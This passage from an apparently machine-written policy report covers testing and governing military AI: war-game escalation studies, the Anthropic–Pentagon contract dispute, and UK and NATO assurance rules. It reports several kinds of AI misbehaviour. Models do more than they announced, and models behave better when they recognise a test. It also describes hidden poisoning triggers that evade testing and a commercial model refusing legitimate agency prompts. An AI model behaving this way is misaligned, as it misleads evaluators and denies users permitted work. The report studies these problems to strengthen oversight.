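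The models also acted differently from what they had announced on about 30 percent of turns. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low stakes, but usually went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. The rules invited bluffing, so this is weak evidence that a model would deceive its own side. But it suggests that asking a model what it would do in a crisis is much less informative than observing what it does.

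Payne also summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

There are good reasons not to read these results as forecasts. No people played Payne's game, so the models are compared with historical leaders, who faced real consequences. One of the two fictional states had a risk-tolerant leader by design, and a model that plays such a leader well will take risks. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, their effect cannot be fully isolated. The sample is small, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested. Most importantly, the models played national leaders, which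 is a different task from drafting an order for a staff officer.

The sensitivity to framing is harder to dismiss, because it could affect ordinary staff work. Suppose a planner asks a model for five ways to respond to a blockade and mentions that the president must decide by midnight. If mentioning the deadline makes the options more forceful, the planner ought to know. Testers could check this without a war game by asking the same question a hundred times with the deadline and a hundred times without it. Experienced officers could then rate how forceful the options are without knowing which version produced them.

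Differences between models matter for the same reason. An earlier study by Payne and a co-author analysed nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, and found that each company's models had a consistent style. When the Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models, it may have changed the kind of advice users get as well as how quickly they get it. Two models could summarise reports equally well but differ in how readily they recommend force, and a benchmark of summaries would not measure that difference.

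### Models that suspect a test

All the methods above assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but that assumption is getting weaker. In 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from the research behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

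A model that considers whether it is being tested will not necessarily act on the thought. Soldiers know when they are in an exercise, and armies still learn from exercises. The thought matters if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the instructions began with a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

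| Model | Took the shortcut, no warning | Took the shortcut, told it was a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model took fewer shortcuts in both conditions, but its improvement looks much larger if testers see only the last column. A buyer who expected 7 shortcuts in 100 tasks would get 34. The work took a couple of days and tested one added line in one task, and its author calls it very tentative.

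Anthropic examined records of its models' internal activity during automated audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) rightly objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without one, readers can't tell whether to trust the audit slightly less or hardly at all. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

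If a model passes all 299 trials of a test like Maven's but recognises every one as a test, the result covers only its behaviour when it recognises a test. Running 299,000 trials would not remove that limitation. Testing a launcher detector only in summer leaves a similar gap, although the presence of snow does not depend on whether the detector is being tested.

A model's ability to recognise tests undermines some evaluation results more than others. A model that misreads a table of fuel stocks will probably misread it whether or not the task looks like a test, so accuracy scores remain fairly good evidence. Evaluations are much weaker evidence of how a model will behave, including whether an agent will stay within its permissions, report its own mistakes or stop when told to. Governability and steerability depend on these behaviours. In the worst case, Apollo Research (2026) warns, a system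 capable of deception could look harmless in every evaluation and act differently once deployed.

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by using real staff work, which the military has in large quantities. An agency could also run an application on live tasks alongside its staff for some months, without using the output, and then compare its work with theirs. Because the inputs would be real, the model would have few signs that it was being tested. This method is slow and covers only the events that happen in those months, which probably would not include a nuclear crisis.

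Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings to detect suspicion that the model doesn't put into words. On a classified network, the evaluators would need security clearances, and the companies would have to give outsiders access to their most valuable property.

The other precaution is to watch the agent while it works. A monitor reads the agent's actions, and often the reasoning it writes out, and blocks anything harmful. Runtime assurance on the X-62A is similar, but its monitor compares a predicted flight path with written limits. No formula defines safe behaviour for an agent handling intelligence reports, so the monitor is commonly another language model, which makes errors of its own. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour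 are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### The case for using them now

Supporters of rapid adoption can accept most of this and still want the models in use. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the study of the Patriot shoot-downs, told the Washington Examiner that the Pentagon's access to these systems was "long overdue". The argument for adoption rests on comparing the models with existing staff work. Tired officers also leave things out of orders, and no one requires them to pass 299 trials. If a model and a reviewer together make fewer mistakes than the staff process they replace, waiting for a near-perfect model means accepting more mistakes in the meantime.

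That is correct but incomplete. It needs error rates for both the old process and the new one, and officials have mostly published time savings. Taking six weeks instead of nine months is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the orders were any good.

Human review lets some errors through, as it does with Maven's alerts. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors in a model's drafts than in a person's, because polished prose contains fewer signs of uncertainty. Some of the time saved would be best used for checking. A corps that drafts its orders in six weeks has months left for planners to look for flaws in them, unless its commander issues them as soon as they are drafted.

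Average performance also doesn't show how errors cluster. Officers who misread a regulation on their own tend to misread it in different ways, and colleagues notice the disagreement. If a thousand officers use the same model, the same misreading can appear in a thousand documents in a week, with no disagreement for colleagues to notice. If somebody does find the fault, however, engineers can correct it everywhere at once.

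The strongest part of the case is starting with low-stakes tasks, because errors do little harm there and people can learn from them where the models fail. GenAI.mil is largely used for such tasks, although its uses have spread. By June 2026 officials were using it to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). An error in one of these injures nobody, but legislators rely on such reports to oversee the military. On the classified networks, however, Claude was already helping with a high-stakes task, suggesting targets in Iran, while most of the workforce was still learning to use a chatbot.

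These models are easier to stop than a drone because they run on servers, where an administrator can cut off a user or an agent without relying on a radio link that could be jammed. But stopping an agent doesn't undo the messages it has sent or the records it has changed. The usual safeguard is to let the agent read files but not alter them, and to require a person's approval before it sends anything. The official who finished four hours of work in 20 minutes at home wanted a model with access to the inbox, but without that access an agent can't email anyone by mistake.

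## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over a contract term. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would accept only a supplier that allowed every lawful use. The two sides disagreed about reliability, because Anthropic said its models were not yet reliable enough to fight wars by themselves. They also disagreed about governability, particularly whether a supplier should have any say in how the military uses a system.

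### From contract talks to a blacklist

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out both sides' emails and statements. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

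In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Under Secretary Emil Michael. On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". Hegseth nevertheless gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two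 threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that the company was both dangerous and essential.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. His formal decision, dated March 3, relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

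### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspends the designation and both bans | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
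| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond. She also found that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description. Under her earlier injunction, the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026).

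The appeals court deferred much more to Hegseth. In April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

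The rulings can both stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws, as the government argued in a filing summarised in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin struck down the wider bans, but the section 4713 exclusion remains in force.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Vincent (2026) reported in October that seventeen former officials from both parties had also asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

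The court appears not to have ruled on the rehearing request by early December. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. A win for Anthropic would not by itself return Claude to military networks, since the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers and had already moved most of its classified work to other models by September.

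### Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous warfare

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In a January email, Amodei said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and denied that it was second-guessing military expertise. Language models sometimes make skewed or mistaken judgements, and the danger grows when they act with little supervision. In the terms of the Pentagon's own principles, Anthropic was arguing that no one had shown Claude to be reliable for autonomous warfare.

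The argument deserves weight because a developer has usually seen more of its model's failures than any customer. But the emails and statements that Lin summarised contain no error rates. "Lethal autonomous warfare" also covers very different tasks, from hunting for soldiers in a town to shooting down missiles over open sea. A model unfit for the first could still be acceptable for the second, but a blanket ban prevents anyone from finding out.

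The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what it may do. Michael asked Amodei to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The department's directive on autonomous weapons also requires tests and reviews. If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic believes, a weapon that depends on it should fail those tests. On this view, a company's ban either duplicates the tests or wrongly blocks a weapon that would pass them.

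That is a good answer as long as the directive stays strict. But the directive is policy, not law, so the Pentagon can waive or rewrite parts of it. A contract that allows "any lawful use" doesn't by itself commit the Pentagon to keeping its current tests, whereas Anthropic's restriction would still have applied under a weaker directive. So the two sides may have disagreed more about who would decide when Claude was ready than about whether it was ready in early 2026.

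Reliability explains less of the disagreement over surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it worried more that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law doesn't help if the law is out of date. A more reliable Claude would make this problem worse, because it would be better at surveillance. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose. The Pentagon therefore had reason to doubt that better test results would settle the whole dispute.

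### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The best evidence for this is Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A crew with a minute to decide, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, couldn't wait for a company to answer the phone. The person who answered would also have neither the secret intelligence nor any responsibility for the result.

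The Pentagon's position applies even if Anthropic isn't malicious, because a commander has to know before an operation which tools will work. If five suppliers each have their own list of forbidden uses, planners have to check every task against all five lists and hope that the companies interpret their terms as the military does. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

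Anthropic replied that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Agreeing on two limits in advance is much less intrusive than approving missions one at a time. The phone call was also an offer to relax a ban, and without that offer the answer would have been no. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

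Michael's memo also complained that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use during active operations. He later said that an unnamed executive had asked a software contractor about that use. He identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it.

The Pentagon was right that it shouldn't have to seek a company's permission during a battle. That is a strong reason to buy a different model, but it does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for non-military work. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's order.

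### What Anthropic could do on classified networks

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it could. Anthropic described its access in sworn statements that the government did not rebut:

- It cannot see what military users ask Claude.
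- It cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is on the Pentagon's systems.
- A deployed model does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it.
- Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

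Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was obeying the usage policy. Its supposed veto was a promise in a contract, which it had no technical means of enforcing. If an operator had put Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have had to find out before it could sue for breach of contract.

The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that Anthropic's real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They said the Pentagon was worried about "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide a harmful behaviour in a future version before delivering it.

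Poisoning is technically harder to rule out. Suppose someone trains a model to give bad advice only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million. Testers who try 10,000 ordinary prompts have about a 1 percent chance of encountering it. Passing the Pentagon's tests is therefore fairly good evidence that a model does its normal work well, but weak evidence that it has no hidden trigger.

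Yet the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box". In May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that unpredictable technology and an untrusted vendor together could justify the designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Because unpredictability doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its rivals, the government's case depended on trust. Lin found no concrete reason to suspect sabotage. Officials had kept negotiating with the company after the designation, and by April they were discussing how to use its new Mythos model.

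A supplier's values can also affect a mission without any sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody at Anthropic had to intervene, because the limits were already part of the product. The company worked with its partners to fix the problem. To a user in a hurry, a refusal is much like a shutdown, and cutting off the supplier's access does not prevent it, so testers have to look for refusals before deployment.

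### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

In June 2026 President Trump turned the Pentagon's view of suppliers into general policy. His memorandum, NSPM-11, requires that no commercial entity be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a national security AI system without government approval. It also has a termination clause, so a supplier that resists the government's conditions risks losing its contract.

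The evidence in Lin's court suggests that Claude already met most of this demand on classified networks. The demand matters more for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where the company might withdraw an old version, tighten a filter or cut off an account at any time. An expired licence could disable a system as effectively as a deliberate shutdown, so the Pentagon would need to check for that too.

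"Materially modify" is the hardest part to apply, because a small edit can greatly change a model's behaviour. In the test by peralice, adding one line of instructions prevented most of Claude Fable 5.2's forbidden shortcuts. An official who judged changes by their length would not have considered that one material. It would be safer to rerun a fixed set of tests after every change and require approval if the results shift by more than an agreed amount.

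The clause restricts suppliers, but operators still need a way to stop the system. A drone that neither its manufacturer nor its crew can switch off would comply with the ban on vendor control and still be ungovernable.

A threat to terminate is also credible only if a replacement is ready. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. It had not finished when that period ended and expected to finish by October, Vincent reported. Lin's injunction complicated the timetable, but the delay still suggests that the Pentagon had come to depend heavily on Claude.

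### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order required new AI contracts to allow any lawful use. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, about two months before the department's wider round of classified agreements.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it was lies. His company had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his view is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

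The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches complicates the Pentagon's complaint. Anthropic relied on a contractual ban that it couldn't enforce. A safety layer, such as a filter that checks each request before the model answers, can block a use. If OpenAI controls such a filter, it has more practical power over a military operation than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon controls it and can switch it off, the filter protects against accidents and misuse by individual staff, but not against a decision by the department. Under NSPM-11, OpenAI would need government approval to tighten the filter if doing so would degrade the system.

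A supplier can also give up the limits built into its model. The Pentagon sought this when it asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". A supplier that accepted both "any lawful use" and a cap on refusals would have very few ways left to prevent a use it thought unsafe.

### Who finds and fixes the faults

When the military keeps a supplier out of its systems, the people who know the model best can't watch for faults. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. But Anthropic can't see the prompts or risk scores on Claude Gov, so it learns of a fault only if the military reports it.

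Suppose a new model misreads a date format once in every 10,000 requests, and engineers need 20 examples to recognise the pattern. A company that handles 10 million requests a day will see the error 1,000 times daily and could spot the pattern within half an hour. A military office that makes 2,000 requests a day will see it once every five days and need 100 days to collect 20 examples. If the Pentagon pooled the records of 500 such offices, it could collect them in about five hours. But secrecy rules may forbid pooling, and somebody in each office still has to notice that the date is wrong.

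The supplier has less of an advantage in finding faults that appear only in military tasks. Civilians rarely ask a chatbot to reconcile two reports on the same missile battery, so a company could monitor all its commercial traffic and never see the model fail at that. Military monitors would be better placed to find such faults, provided the military hires and trains them.

The military still needs Anthropic to fix faults in Claude, because only Anthropic can supply a new version. Letting the company install it directly would be fastest, but would also let it make unapproved changes, which the Pentagon fears. Having the military test each version first prevents such changes, but leaves the known fault in service during testing. If the fault is dangerous, operators can go back to an earlier model or stop using the affected function.

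In a workable arrangement, the supplier could propose changes, and the military would decide whether to install them. Company engineers with security clearances could examine failures on the classified network but not alter anything. This is much like how the Pentagon already approved new versions of Claude, except that supplier staff could also see what went wrong. It would cost more than letting the company monitor remotely, and a department that uses several suppliers would need a team for each.

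## British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles for military AI in 2022. They include reliability but not governability, although a principle on responsibility requires clearly defined means of human control. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a ministry directive better known as JSP 936, sets out the rules for applying them. It covers target-recognition software and language models for personnel work, but not office tools whose output carries little risk. Reliability in the British sense includes robustness, which the Pentagon's 2020 principles left out.

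### Who answers for a system and who approves it

Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have one, from the Army to a state-owned steelmaker. These officers make sure that named people are responsible for each stage of a system's life. When developers hand a system over to the organisation that will use it, that organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year, each organisation's board sends the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a statement of assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check.

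The "risk owner", the person accountable for the risk that a particular system will fail, judges whether the evidence for that system is good enough. The senior officers don't test or certify anything. The level of approval depends on a rating that combines the severity and likelihood of a failure.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent under secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
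| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. This rewards projects for adding safeguards, but it can hide a danger if a safeguard is weaker than assessors assumed. In 2003, assessors who counted on Patriot crews to overrule the software could have given the system a low risk rating.

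### What a project has to show

Before a system enters use, its project team must define the operating conditions and show that the AI performs acceptably across them, including at their edges, and behaves safely outside them. A separate group verifies the results on data that the developers did not use. The directive sets no error rate, only a rule that confidence should match the risk of failure. Unlike the American principles, it offers a benchmark for AI that replaces a person or an older system, since the team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. That argument works only if somebody has measured how often the old method failed.

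The team must also set limits on the system's behaviour, for instance in space or time. Once the system is in service, its users must monitor its performance and surroundings. After an update, testers have to check old behaviours as well as new ones, because a model can lose one ability while learning another.

If a system behaves unacceptably, the ministry must take it out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it. This rule is the nearest British equivalent to governability. The directive doesn't expressly require an off switch, though halting a drone "in a safe manner" would be hard without one.

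Much of this is still an aspiration. The directive's cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and a team that can't meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the added risk. In October 2025 the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage" and named a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant problem. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that the duties to monitor and reassess systems are not yet reflected in contracts, so a supplier may have no obligation to help when a system's performance drifts.

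The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook that turns the directive into practical steps, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. It appears not to have published a new version by early December.

### An assurance case for a mine-hunting drone

JSP 936 requires project teams to include the risks of AI in their safety cases. A safety case is a type of assurance case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or dependable for a stated use. Writers start with the main claim, break it into smaller claims that they can test, and attach evidence to each.

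Suppose the Royal Navy wants an underwater drone that searches shipping channels with sonar and marks anything that looks like a mine. The top claim might be that the drone is dependable enough to use in clearing sandy channels 10 to 40 metres deep for shipping, with a separate team destroying the mines it marks.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| It finds at least 95 percent of mines in the stated waters | In sea trials it found all 59 dummy mines | Real mines may look different on sonar, and storms may bury them |
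| It stops when told | It obeyed all 299 stop signals, which testers sent by sound from various distances | Ship noise, or layers of warm and cold water, may block the signal |
| It fails safely | Testers cut its power, its link and its navigation in turn. Each time it floated up, and the control station marked the rest of its route as unsearched | It may surface in front of a ship, and testers tried only one fault at a time |

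The trial counts come from the formula used for Maven's detector. At 95 percent confidence, 59 detections with no misses support a detection rate of at least 95 percent, and 299 signals obeyed with no failures support a compliance rate of at least 99 percent.

The sub-claims also depend on each other. When the drone can't receive the stop signal, the Navy has to rely on it to detect the lost link and surface by itself. A reviewer who sees this dependence in the written case can ask for more tests of how the drone responds to a lost link.

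A pass-or-fail test of detection would end with the 59 dummy mines. The writers of an assurance case also have to explain why that result is good enough for sending ships through the channel, and here it isn't. If the channel contains ten mines and the drone has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

A second search would cut this to about 2.5 percent if the misses were independent, but a drone that misses a buried mine once will probably miss it again. The writers would have to weaken the top claim, for example by calling the drone dependable only for a first search, with a different sensor checking the channel afterwards.

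The case also helps identify which evidence still applies when something changes. If the Navy moves the drone to a rocky seabed, the detection trials no longer apply, but most of the evidence about stopping the drone probably still does.

### Arguing for a decision already taken

The people who write an assurance case usually work for the supplier or the project office, both of which want approval. They can start from the conclusion and collect whatever evidence supports it.

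In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. He blamed the Ministry of Defence, the manufacturer and the company that was supposed to give independent advice.

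Even honest reviewers may disagree about whether to accept an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a workshop report, found that objective criteria for acceptance are hard to set, though ideally different auditors would always reach the same verdict. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science, and the ministry is already short of qualified people.

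Defenders of the method reply that critics can challenge a written argument, whereas a test score alone doesn't show the assumptions behind it. A team that wants approval can also choose easy test conditions as readily as it can write a slanted case. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method, but with shorter "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong.

That reply is persuasive if the case is written early enough and its reviewer can reject it. If the Navy starts writing the case before it orders the drones, a doubt about buried mines can still change the design, but after it has bought 50, that doubt is mainly an obstacle to approval.

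### How the American approach differs

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | The risk owner, then officials or ministers according to the risk rating | Military testers, an independent director for major programmes, and three senior officials for some autonomous weapons |
| Whether the rule binds | Compulsory for ministry staff, but policy, not law | The weapons directive is also policy, but statutes require some of the testing and reporting |
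| What is published | The directive and a summary of the annual statements | The weapons directive and the manual for testing AI |

The United States has stronger independent evaluation, through its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. JSP 936 only recommends independent ethics assurance for large or ethically significant projects. Britain's scheme covers more systems, because it rates AI by risk whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. Software that recommends targets, like Maven, falls outside the Pentagon's weapons directive but would need a risk rating under the British scheme.

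Neither Britain nor the United States publishes enough for an outsider to check a particular system. Britain replaced the directive's references to internal policies with a placeholder and has not released its guidance on rating ethical risks. Its 2025 report doesn't name any AI systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) are a little more specific, recording that the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed outside experts on how they were applying the rules. In the United States, the annual report on approvals of autonomous weapons goes to Congress and may stay secret.

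The two countries' methods may be converging. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that the Pentagon organise its evidence around explicit "assurance claims", much as in the mine-hunting case, and maintain them while a system is in service.

### NATO's unfinished standard

NATO's principles closely resemble the American ones, but the alliance has struggled to turn them into a standard that engineers can test systems against. In February 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for companies and institutions, which it expected to finish by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). JSP 936 still described the standard as under development in November 2024, and there appears to be no public sign that NATO had issued it by early December 2026.

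In the meantime, the people running NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. According to NATO, the review board also produces toolkits, which member states may use or ignore. A Pentagon official said at a conference that his team had helped write one by adapting the Pentagon's toolkit to NATO's principles. He later told Breaking Defense that NATO's version is not public.

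NATO has fielded AI without a common standard, including its version of the Maven Smart System, but the lack of one makes sharing harder. If a Dutch drone clears a channel for a British frigate, the responsible British officer must be satisfied that the drone meets British policy, whatever the Dutch navy has concluded. If all 32 members judged each other's evidence separately, they would need to make 992 judgements for a single type of system. With a common standard, each country could certify its own system once, provided the others trusted its testers.

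### Commitments beyond the alliance

The United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain but not Russia or China. Its clauses closely follow the Pentagon's two principles. States should give military AI explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and nobody inspects compliance, so a government can endorse it without changing how it tests military AI.

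Support for a separate series of summits on military AI has shrunk. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the outcome of the first summit in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the outcome of the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, 85 states attended the third in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 signed the declaration there, according to Dawn. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

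Under the A Coruña text, states are only to "promote" robust testing and "consider" risk assessments before deployment, where JSP 936 would use "must". The American absence is weak evidence of a retreat from testing, since President Trump's memorandum that June required testing. RSIS links the absence to worsening relations between the United States and Europe, among other causes.

The Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, could eventually produce stronger rules. The treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted possible elements of an agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the group's later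 draft and said it captured much of what states had come to agree on.

On November 21, 2026, the member states agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions need consensus, so any state can block them.

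Some observers want to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where a few opponents couldn't block it. That would probably produce stricter rules, but the countries that build many of these weapons could stay out. Even if they joined, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two identical drones may run different software, and an update after the inspection could let either of them choose its own targets.

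## The Pentagon's drive for speed and an audit of ten AI projects

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed the main goal of the Pentagon's AI work in a strategy he signed on January 9, 2026. Seven months earlier he had cut most of the staff of the office that judges whether new weapons work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since reviewed that cut, the Pentagon's testing policies and ten of its AI projects.

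### The January 2026 strategy

In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Users had to give a first demonstration of each project within six months.

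Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to measure how quickly the seven projects put AI into service and to report the figures monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The office also ranks a wider group of AI projects by "speed and impact". It must measure how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions, and future funding depends mainly on those two measures.

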